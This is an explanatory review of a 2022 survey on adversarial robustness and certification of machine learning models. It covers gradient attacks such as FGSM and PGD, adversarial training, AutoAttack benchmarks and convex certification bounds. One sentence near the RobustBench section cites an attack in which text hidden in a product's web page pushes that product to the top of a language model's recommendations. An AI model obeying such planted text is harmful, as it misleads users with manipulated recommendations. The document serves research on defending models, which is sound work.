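# "An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models" by Brendon Anderson, Tanmay Gautam and Somayeh Sojoudi

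## What is this survey, and what does it mean by a robust model?

A machine learning model is robust if its answers stay correct when noise or an attacker corrupts its inputs. "An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models" (2022) surveys how to train such models and how to prove that a trained model is robust. Brendon Anderson, Tanmay Gautam and Somayeh Sojoudi wrote it at the University of California, Berkeley. Sojoudi works in optimization and control, the mathematics of finding the best decisions and of using feedback to steer physical systems such as power grids. She often studies when a hard optimization problem has an easier substitute that a computer can solve reliably, a question that also comes up throughout the survey.

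The survey was intended for control engineers. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi presented it as a discussion paper at the Symposium on System Structure and Control of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), held in Montreal from 27 to 30 September 2022. They had posted the text on arXiv on 15 August and revised it on the symposium's opening day. The *Publications* page on Anderson's website lists it among peer-reviewed conference papers and marks Anderson and Gautam as equal first authors. The survey is not among the 25 papers listed in the proceedings volume (IFAC, 2022), probably because it was a discussion paper. IFAC's *For Authors*, the instructions for the 2025 symposium, exclude discussion papers from the proceedings series. They also limit such papers to two pages, and the survey is far longer, so the rules may have been different in 2022. The dblp bibliography page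 *Somayeh Sojoudi* lists only the preprint, and no journal version has turned up.

The survey begins with the common mathematical definitions of robustness. It then covers attacks on trained models, training methods that resist them, and proofs of robustness, first by optimization and then by adding random noise to the input. It ends with four open problems. Its premise is that a safety-critical system has to work in the worst case, not just most of the time. The selection leans towards the authors' own research, with at least nine of the cited works by Sojoudi and co-authors. These are concentrated in a few areas, including convex formulations of robust training, ways of splitting a proof into smaller cases, and noise that varies with the input.

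### From the average case to the worst case

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers. Each example is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its correct output, say a photograph and its label. The model $f_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output lies from the correct one. The standard recipe, empirical risk minimization, picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $N$ examples:

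$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

The average hides rare failures, which matters a good deal if someone is looking for them. The examples also stand in for the inputs the model will receive later, but those inputs may come from a different source.

Robust optimization, a branch of operations research older than modern machine learning, deals with the first problem. The survey's references go back to A. L. Soyster's 1973 work on linear programs with inexact data. Suppose a decision $z$ has a cost $g(z,u)$ that depends on some unknown quantity $u$. Stochastic optimization assumes a probability distribution $P$ for $u$ and minimizes the expected cost. Robust optimization assumes only that $u$ lies in a stated uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, and minimizes the largest cost over that set:

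$$\min_z \; \mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}\,[g(z,u)] \qquad\text{against}\qquad \min_z \; \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}} \; g(z,u).$$

Stochastic and robust optimization can select different plans. Suppose one plan costs 10 on ninety-nine days out of a hundred and 1,000 on the remaining day, while another costs 25 every day. Stochastic optimization selects the first because its mean cost is lower, at 19.9. Robust optimization selects the second because its worst-case cost is lower. The robust rule doesn't require knowing the odds of the bad day, but someone has to decide which days belong in $\mathcal{U}$. If the set is too small, the guarantee is worth little, and if it is too large, the decision is overly cautious.

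For one familiar problem the worst case has an exact formula. Least squares fits coefficients $w$ so that $Aw$ comes close to $b$, where $A$ is a matrix of measurements and $b$ a vector of targets. Now let an adversary add any matrix $\Delta$ to the measurements, provided that its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most $\rho$. Then

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le \rho} \|(A+\Delta)w - b\|_2 \;=\; \|Aw-b\|_2 + \rho\,\|w\|_2 .$$

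Minimizing the worst-case error is therefore the same as minimizing the ordinary error plus a penalty on large coefficients. Statisticians have long used this kind of penalty, called regularization, to stop models from fitting noise.

For the proof, let $r = Aw-b$ be the error on the unaltered data. By the triangle inequality, the altered error $\|r+\Delta w\|_2$ is at most $\|r\|_2 + \|\Delta w\|_2$, and the second term is at most $\rho\|w\|_2$. The adversary can attain this bound by choosing $\Delta = \rho\, r w^\top / (\|r\|_2\|w\|_2)$, which increases the error in its existing direction. (If $r$ is zero, any unit vector can replace $r/\|r\|_2$.) As an invented example, suppose one fit has error 1.0 and coefficients of length 10, and another has error 1.3 and coefficients of length 2. With $\rho = 0.05$, their worst-case errors are 1.5 and 1.4, so the second fit is safer even though its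 error on the recorded data is larger.

The result goes back to El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), who let both $A$ and $b$ vary in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* and solved the problem with about as much computation as one standard matrix decomposition. When $b$ is also uncertain, the penalty becomes $\rho\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2+1}$, which follows from applying the formula above to the matrix $[A\;\,b]$ and the vector $(w,-1)$. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out how far the equivalence extends. Bounding each column of $\Delta$ separately gives the Lasso, whose penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values tends to set many of them to zero.

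The equivalence fails when each entry is bounded separately. Bertsimas and Copenhaver could only place the worst case between two penalties that differ by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of data points, which is a factor of 100 for 10,000 points. They also proved that where the equivalence fails, the robust problem and the penalized problem may have no solution in common, whatever the weight of the penalty. So "robustness is regularization" is a theorem about particular pairs of loss and uncertainty set, and does not hold in general. Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, and no comparable formula for the inner maximum is available for them. Most of the survey's later material covers ways to approximate or bound that maximum.

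### When the data source itself is uncertain

The second weakness of empirical risk minimization is that the source of the data may change between training and use, a problem called distribution shift. The survey gives two examples in which the model itself causes the change. In performative prediction, a term from Perdomo and colleagues (2020), people react to a model's forecasts. Once a bank uses a scoring rule to decide who gets a loan, applicants adjust what the rule measures, so later applicants no longer resemble those in the training data. In behavioral cloning, a controller learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. A small error puts it in a situation the expert never encountered, and it makes further errors because it has no example to copy.

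Distributionally robust optimization applies the worst-case rule to the distribution. Let $\hat P_N$ be the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $N$ training examples the weight $1/N$, and let $D$ be some measure of distance between distributions. The problem is then

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, D(Q,\hat P_N)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)].$$

The adversary now picks a whole distribution $Q$ within distance $\rho$ of the data. If the distance is zero only between identical distributions, setting $\rho = 0$ gives empirical risk minimization. If the adversary may instead choose any distribution on a fixed set $\mathcal{U}$, it will put all the weight on the worst point, and the problem becomes ordinary robust optimization. The idea of optimizing against a worst-case distribution goes back at least to a 1957 inventory problem by Herbert Scarf, which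 the survey cites.

What the adversary can do depends on $D$. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that every distribution in a set built on this divergence gives zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability under the reference. If the reference is a finite sample, the adversary can therefore only reweight the recorded examples. It can give hard photographs more weight, for example, but cannot alter their pixels. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that if the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback-Leibler set around the sample contains it with probability zero.

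The Wasserstein distance avoids this. If distributions are pictured as heaps of sand, it measures the least effort needed to reshape one heap into another, based on how much sand must move and how far. A Wasserstein set around the sample contains both continuous and discrete distributions, and with a suitable radius it covers the true distribution with a stated confidence. It also allows the adversary to shift an image slightly, which is necessary for modeling adversarial attacks.

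The formula addresses the survey's two examples less completely. Its set of distributions is fixed in advance, but in both examples the shift depends on the model. The guarantee therefore holds only if the shift caused by the finished model stays within $\rho$, which must be shown separately.

### Small changes to a single input

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model's answer changes. The limit needs a measure of size, and that measure is a norm. Three are common. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes. The attack radius is the largest size allowed. Together, a norm and a radius $r$ define a threat model, the stated set of changes that an attacker may make:

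$$\mathcal{X} = \{x : \|x-\bar x\|_p \le r\},$$

where $\bar x$ is the original input. The choice of norm is far from a formality. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 allows each of the 784 pixels to change by a tenth of the brightness range. Measured in $\ell_2$, such a change can be as long as 2.8, while an attacker with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1 could make that tenth-of-the-range change to just one pixel. A claim of robustness "at radius 0.1" therefore means nothing until the norm is named.

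Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi consider only deliberate attacks, the standard case in the literature, though some researchers study random corruption. Making a model resist such attacks is again a robust optimization problem, with $\mathcal{X}$ as the uncertainty set and the loss as the objective. Adversarial training tries to solve this problem.

How does this relate to robustness against a change of distribution? The survey presents the distributional kind as the more general one. Its source is Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, a workshop paper of 2017 whose starting point was a gap in the theory: adversarial training sets an adversary on the training examples, and it is less clear what follows for examples the model has not seen. The link becomes exact with a strict version of the Wasserstein distance, written $W_\infty$.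 Two distributions lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other in $W_\infty$ if one can be reshaped into the other without moving any grain of sand farther than $\varepsilon$. For a data distribution $P$, and with labels held fixed,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big] \;=\; \max_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)].$$

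On the left side, the adversary perturbs each input separately, while on the right it chooses a perturbed distribution. The two sides are equal because moving each input to its worst neighbour produces a distribution that the right side allows, and no allowed distribution can do more damage, since none requires moving any input by more than $\varepsilon$. Other Wasserstein distances limit the average movement, so an adversary can move a few inputs a long way if it leaves most of them alone.

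*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies the equality to tampered training data, a use that is not obvious from the one-input view. If an attacker moves each training example by at most $\varepsilon$, the clean distribution lies within $\varepsilon$ of the tampered one. The adversarial loss on the tampered data is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the clean data, and adversarial training lowers that bound. The survey does not take this approach; its chapters on training and proof deal with changes to one input at a time.

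### Control in the abstract, classifiers in the body

The abstract presents the spread of learning algorithms in data-driven control systems, where safety-critical operations must remain reliable, as the motivation for the survey. Most of the body is about static classifiers, with collections of labelled images as benchmarks, and the question is whether a label changes. Control comes up briefly, in attacks on reinforcement learning policies and noise-based protection for them. The survey also cites two papers with control systems in their titles, Xiang and Johnson (2018) and Everett, Habibi and How (2020), but it uses them for their ways of partitioning a network's input set.

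A classifier labels each image separately, whereas a controller's output moves a machine whose new state becomes the controller's next input. To prove that this loop is safe, a program has to compute, step by step, sets that contain every state the system can reach from a range of starting states. Each set is a little too large, and the next step starts from it, so the excess can grow until the proof fails even though the controller is safe.

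In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks for this kind of verification. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, smaller than some networks that tools can verify in isolation. One benchmark, a spacecraft that must keep below a distance-dependent speed limit for 40 seconds while docking, remained unsolved for another year. Simulated runs looked stable, but the enclosure computed by one tool, CORA, grew very large over time. Another, JuliaReach, proved the property only after halving the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, since both the controller and the physics are fairly simple.

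In a pendulum benchmark, three tools assumed that the controller updates its command at fixed intervals, and verified it. The fourth, immrax, assumed continuous feedback and found a run that misses the required region. The network was the same in both cases, so safety also depended on the timing of the feedback, which no threat model in the survey's sense would capture. Three tools also showed that the controller of a simulated airplane, trained by behavioral cloning, violates its specification. Sasaki and colleagues do not say whether distribution shift caused the violation.

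The classifier methods are still useful inside the control loop. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools, extends a verifier that was built for networks in isolation and belongs to the same family as a method the survey singles out for its results. Robust training can also speed up verification. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds and had to split the problem repeatedly to verify a conventionally trained controller, but took only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained against sets of perturbed states. Distributional robustness has been applied to control separately. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists several studies from 2023 and 2024 on optimal control under a Wasserstein set of distributions, all later than the survey.

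## How does the survey explain attacks and the training that resists them?

An attacker of a trained classifier solves the inner half of the robust problem by keeping the parameters fixed and searching the threat model for an input with a high loss. Anderson and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows and wants. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, which show how quickly the loss changes with each input number. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, while a non-targeted attack aims for any wrong answer. Real attackers rarely have the full model, but most research on defenses relies on white-box attacks because they come closer to the worst case.

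### From a gradient to an adversarial example

White-box attacks come in two families. Optimization-based attacks look for the smallest change that alters the answer. An early one, by Szegedy and colleagues (2014), picks a wrong label $t$ and searches the valid images $x'$ for the minimum of

$$c\,\|x-x'\|_2 + \mathcal{L}(x',t).$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original, and the second pulls the answer towards $t$. Anderson and colleagues describe increasing $c$ until the answer flips. This looks like a mistake, because $c$ multiplies the distance and so has to decrease.

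Gradient-based attacks fix the size of the change and raise the loss as far as they can. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does it in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each input coordinate by the full radius $\epsilon$ in the direction of its sign. If the loss were linear, no change of that $\ell_\infty$ size could increase it more.

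Suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, −2, 3) and answers "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The inputs (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) give a score of 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.3, so the answer is yes. An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.1 lowers the first and third, whose weights are positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The new inputs (0.1, 0.2, 0) give a score of 0.1 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.3, so the answer becomes no. The score has fallen by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6, which is the largest change allowed per input times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum tends to grow with the number of inputs. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in the score.

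Networks are not linear, and one long step can miss the worst input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{X}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t,y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{X}}$ moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point in it. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this just means clipping each coordinate. In the linear example, with steps of 0.04, each coordinate has moved 0.04 after one step and 0.08 after two. A third step would bring the total to 0.12, so the projection cuts it back to 0.1. PGD ends at the same point as FGSM here, but on a network the gradient changes between steps, and the results can differ widely. Attackers often start PGD from several random points in the set and keep the best result. Anderson and colleagues attribute part of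 PGD's computational load to the projection, but clipping takes little compute. Most of the compute goes to the gradient, since every step needs another forward and backward pass through the network.

Black-box attackers don't have access to the target model's gradient. One method queries the target, trains a substitute model on the outputs, and runs a white-box attack on the substitute. This works because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others trained on the same data. Other methods estimate the gradient from changes in the output, or move an image along the boundary between two classes until it looks like the original.

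### Four kinds of adversarial training

The earliest of the survey's four training methods adds FGSM examples to every training step. It minimizes $\alpha\mathcal{L}(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(x',y)$, usually with $\alpha = 0.5$, which weights clean and altered inputs equally. Its main flaw is label leakage, where the model does better on FGSM examples than on clean images. FGSM computes its change from the true label in one predictable step, so the model can learn to infer the label from the change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained this way at large radii had no robustness to PGD. At small radii the loss is often nearly linear, so FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD.

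Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead, using it to approximate the inner maximum of the robust problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

In each training step, PGD alters a batch of examples to raise the loss under the current parameters, and an ordinary update then changes the parameters to lower the loss on the altered batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this update, because the gradient of the loss at an exact inner maximum can also be used to lower that maximum. But the theorem assumes a smooth loss, which ReLU networks don't have, and an exact maximum, which PGD doesn't provide, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental.

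The 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues set the standard for years. On MNIST, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, their network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same network reached 99.2% on clean images but only 6.4% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, they used a radius of 8 out of 255 brightness levels and reached 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. With seven PGD steps per update, as on CIFAR-10, training needs about eight times as many passes through the network as ordinary training.

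Ensemble adversarial training takes its adversarial examples from other, already trained models. The examples no longer depend on the model being trained, which makes it harder for that model to learn a trick against its own attacker. Anderson and colleagues present the method mainly as a defense against black-box attacks. It does little against an attacker with full access to the model, because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, PGD still reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

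The fourth kind comes from the survey's own research group and is the most mathematical. A network with one hidden layer computes $\sum_j \max(0, x^\top u_j)\,\alpha_j$, where $u_j$ and $\alpha_j$ are the weights into and out of neuron $j$. Each neuron is either on or off for a given training example. If this on-off pattern were known in advance, the neuron would be linear on the examples that switch it on, and fitting it would be a convex problem, in which every local optimum is global. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) listed every pattern possible for the data, gave each its own weights, and added linear constraints to keep each set of weights consistent with its pattern. Their convex problem has the same optimal value as ordinary training if the network is wide enough, and $n+1$ neurons always suffice for $n$ examples.

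The number of patterns can be enormous. For just 40 points in a plane the upper bound is 11,239. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, sampled patterns at random instead, and on those 40 points the loss hardly improved beyond 128 of them. To make the training adversarial, they required each pattern to survive every allowed change to the data:

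$$(2D_i - I)\,X v_i \;\ge\; \epsilon\,\|v_i\|_1 .$$

Here $X$ holds the training inputs, $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that represents pattern $i$, and $v_i$ contains that pattern's weights. The right side is the radius times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the linear example. With the patterns fixed, the worst perturbation also has an exact formula for common loss functions, so a solver can find the global optimum without running PGD.

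Anderson and colleagues say that the convex reformulation has the same optimal value as the original problem. This is true of ordinary training, but for adversarial training, Bai and colleagues prove only that the convex problem gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because its constraints exclude networks in which a perturbation switches a neuron on or off.

Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021) ran small experiments in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*. They separated two CIFAR-10 classes using 600 images, each reduced to 147 numbers, and networks with at most 72 hidden neurons.

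| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, by gradient descent | 79.56% | 45.60% |
| Ordinary, convex | 81.01% | 0.36% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 76.56% | 62.44% |
| Adversarial, convex | 78.36% | 66.81% |

Convex adversarial training beat PGD training on both measures. In the second row, solving the ordinary problem more completely produced a network with almost no robustness. Convex training is hard to scale. In tests by Bai and colleagues of ordinary training on 11,809 MNIST images of two digits, a general convex solver took about four hours, their faster algorithm took 13 minutes, and gradient descent took 74 seconds.

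### Does PGD find the worst case?

Anderson and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say Mądry and colleagues showed that the inputs PGD finds "are indeed the worst-case adversarial examples". Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images, and the runs ended in different places but at almost the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but they explicitly left open that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. Gautam and Sojoudi, who co-wrote the survey, had been more careful in a paper with Bai posted seven months earlier, where they wrote that "there is no guarantee that PGD will find the true worst-case adversary".

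By then there was direct evidence against the stronger claim. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD can fail because of its fixed step size or because the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in its answer grows. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a thousand changes none of its answers, but the gradient can then round to zero, so that PGD stops changing the input and the network looks robust when it is not.

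Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, one with the usual loss and one with a new loss. The new loss divides the gap between the scores of the right class and a wrong one by another gap between scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect. The third attack looks for the smallest harmful change, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the improved PGD with the usual loss and 0% against the version with the new loss.

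Mądry and colleagues' own models held up well under AutoAttack, which lowered their accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. On MNIST, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to 88.56%, while the two PGD variants lowered it only to 90.57%, so gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples. PGD training therefore works, though not for the reason the survey gives. It needs attacks strong enough to teach the network something general, not the exact worst case. Even FGSM may be enough if it starts from a random point. Wong and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 model that way, and it scored 43.21% under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point below Mądry and colleagues' model.

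AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, so its result is an upper limit on true robustness. For one MNIST model, this limit is nearly exact, because accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%.

### A common test for defenses

The survey ends by calling for a standard evaluation across attacks, because a defense may stop some attacks and fail against others. It does not mention AutoAttack or *RobustBench* (2020), the public leaderboard built on it, although both were about two years old by then. RobustBench fixes the dataset, norm and radius, runs AutoAttack on every model, and accepts outside results from attacks designed for a particular defense. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model in each category as of July 2026, next to the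 clean accuracy of the best ordinary model.

| Dataset and threat model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10 this is 31 points better than Mądry and colleagues' model under the same attack. ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of larger photographs, was well beyond what early robust training could handle. The ImageNet figure is for half the radius. All four leading models date from 2024, and Bunzel found no newer model on the leaderboard. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have turned to other problems.

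RobustBench allows defenses to be compared within a threat model, but not across threat models. A high score against tiny pixel changes is little evidence that a model will resist stickers on a stop sign, an attack the survey illustrates, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot.

A standard test is even harder to create for language models. Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the problems are now less clearly defined than they were for images, and harder to solve and measure. An image attack has a radius and succeeds if the label changes, but a text prompt has no natural radius, and whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgment. Bai (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Optimization for Deep Learning and Media Generation*, a dissertation that Sojoudi supervised, discusses an attack that no norm describes,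 in which text hidden in a product's web page could push that product to the top of a language model's recommendations.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Anderson and colleagues say that PGD training significantly lowers clean accuracy, but they give no figures. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy fell about 8 points, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. Bunzel compared each robust model on the leaderboard with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 points (CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$) to 17.5 points (CIFAR-100). These averages are rough because about half of the matches rely on a related architecture. The average gap was 7.7 to 29.5 points when the robust models were compared with the best ordinary model of any design. An organization that expects few attacks may reasonably decide that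 robustness isn't worth this loss of accuracy.

Sojoudi's group responded by combining two finished models, one robust and one accurate. The mixed classifier averages their predicted probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{standard}}(x).$$

The mixture can resist attacks even though the standard model is vulnerable to them, because, as Bai observed, robust models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose there are two classes and the robust model has weight $\alpha = 0.6$. On a clean image, the robust model narrowly errs, giving the right class a probability of 0.45, but the standard model gives it 0.99, so the mixture gives it 0.67 and is correct. On an attacked image, the standard model gives the right class only 0.01, but the robust model gives it 0.90, so the mixture gives it 0.54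 and is still correct. If the robust model had given it only 0.80, the mixture would have given it 0.48 and failed. In general, if an attack can make the standard model give a wrong class a probability of 1, the robust model's probability for the right class must exceed its probability for any other class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

MixedNUTS, published by Bai, Zhou, Patel and Sojoudi in 2024, therefore reshapes the robust model's scores to widen the difference in confidence. It adds three parameters and retrains neither model. On CIFAR-100 it raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. In a comparison with RobustBench models, Bai ranks it third for robustness on CIFAR-10 and second on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with higher clean accuracy than any single robust model.

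HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* lists adaptive smoothing, the group's earlier version, at 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is 1.6 points more clean accuracy and 7.2 points less robust accuracy than the table's leader. The two systems use different robust networks, so the difference isn't due to mixing alone. Mixing offers better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, but it doesn't eliminate the trade-off, and it requires running two networks.

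### Why are deep networks vulnerable at all?

The first open problem in the survey is the lack of a unified theory of adversarial examples. One of the three partial explanations it lists is that networks seem to be more vulnerable when they memorize more of their training data. Another, from Jo and Bengio (2017), is that image networks learn surface statistics, such as regularities of texture, instead of the objects that people see. Since models trained on the same data would learn the same regularities, this could also explain why attacks made for one model can fool others.

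The third explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), is that images contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They altered training images slightly so that a standard network assigned them to another class, then labelled them with that class. Nearly every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. Yet a fresh network trained on it classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

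If that is right, some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied an artificial problem with one robust feature that is right, say, 95% of the time and many weak ones. Together the weak features are almost always right, but an attacker can reverse them all with small shifts. In that case, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. It is less clear whether photographs work the same way, since people easily recognize slightly altered photographs.

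A newer theory attributes vulnerability to attacks to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons and interfere with one another. An attacker could then make many small input changes whose interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that vulnerability rose as superposition appeared in small artificial networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that, in such networks, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, Gorton and Lewis tested only one direction, using adversarial training to change superposition. That training alters much else in a network, so the result fits the theory but does not establish superposition as the main cause of vulnerability in networks of realistic size.

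## How does it explain proofs of robustness by optimization?

Anderson and colleagues say researchers turned to certificates, which are mathematical proofs of robustness, because nearly every proposed defense seemed to meet an attack that beat it. A certificate covers every input in the threat model, including those that no attack has tried. It does not guarantee that the answer is right, because a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the certified region, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified images that the model classifies correctly.

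### The certification problem

A classifier $f$ gives each class a score and picks the highest. Suppose it assigns the original input to class $i^*$. For a rival class $i$, let $c$ be the vector with 1 in position $i^*$, −1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $c^\top f(x)$ is the lead of the chosen class over the rival. The certification problem is to find the smallest lead over the allowed inputs:

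$$p^* = \min_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \; c^\top f(x).$$

If $p^*$ is not negative, no allowed change to the image gives the rival class a higher score. With ten classes, there are nine such problems per image, one for each rival class. PGD also searches for a small lead, but any value it finds is at or above $p^*$, so it can disprove robustness but cannot prove it.

The problem is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. It is hard because ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that does this on purpose in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For a clause such as "A or B or not C", a neuron can compute $\max(0,\, C-A-B)$, which is 1 if the clause is false and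 0 if it is true. Other neurons rule out values strictly between 0 and 1. An algorithm that could always certify such networks quickly could also quickly decide whether a formula has a solution.

Most methods avoid the exact problem by replacing the set of possible outputs with a larger convex set and minimizing over that. The minimum $p'$ over the larger set cannot exceed $p^*$, so $p' \ge 0$ proves robustness. A negative $p'$ is inconclusive, because every bad output in the larger set may lie outside the original one.

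### Intervals, triangles and matrices

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to compare the methods. Let

$$h(x) = 0.2 + x + 2\max(0,-x) - \max(0,x), \qquad -1\le x\le 1,$$

be the lead of the chosen class. For positive $x$ it equals 0.2, and for negative $x$ it equals $0.2-x$, which is larger. The true minimum is 0.2 and the network is robust.

Interval bounds keep only the smallest and largest values that each part can take. Here $x$ is at least −1, the first neuron at least 0 and the second at most 1, which gives $0.2-1+0-1=-1.8$. The bound is loose because it allows $x$ to be −1 in one term and 1 in another. But interval bounds take very little compute, so Gowal and colleagues (2018) were able to compute them during training.

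Wong and Kolter (2018) instead keep track of how a neuron's output depends on its input. If the input $z$ to a ReLU lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, they replace the equation $a=\max(0,z)$ by three inequalities:

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

Together these describe a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. All the constraints are now linear, so a linear program can find the minimum. In the example, the minimum is −0.3, at $x=0$, where the relaxation lets the second neuron output 0.5 although its real output is 0. This bound is much better than −1.8, but it still doesn't prove robustness.

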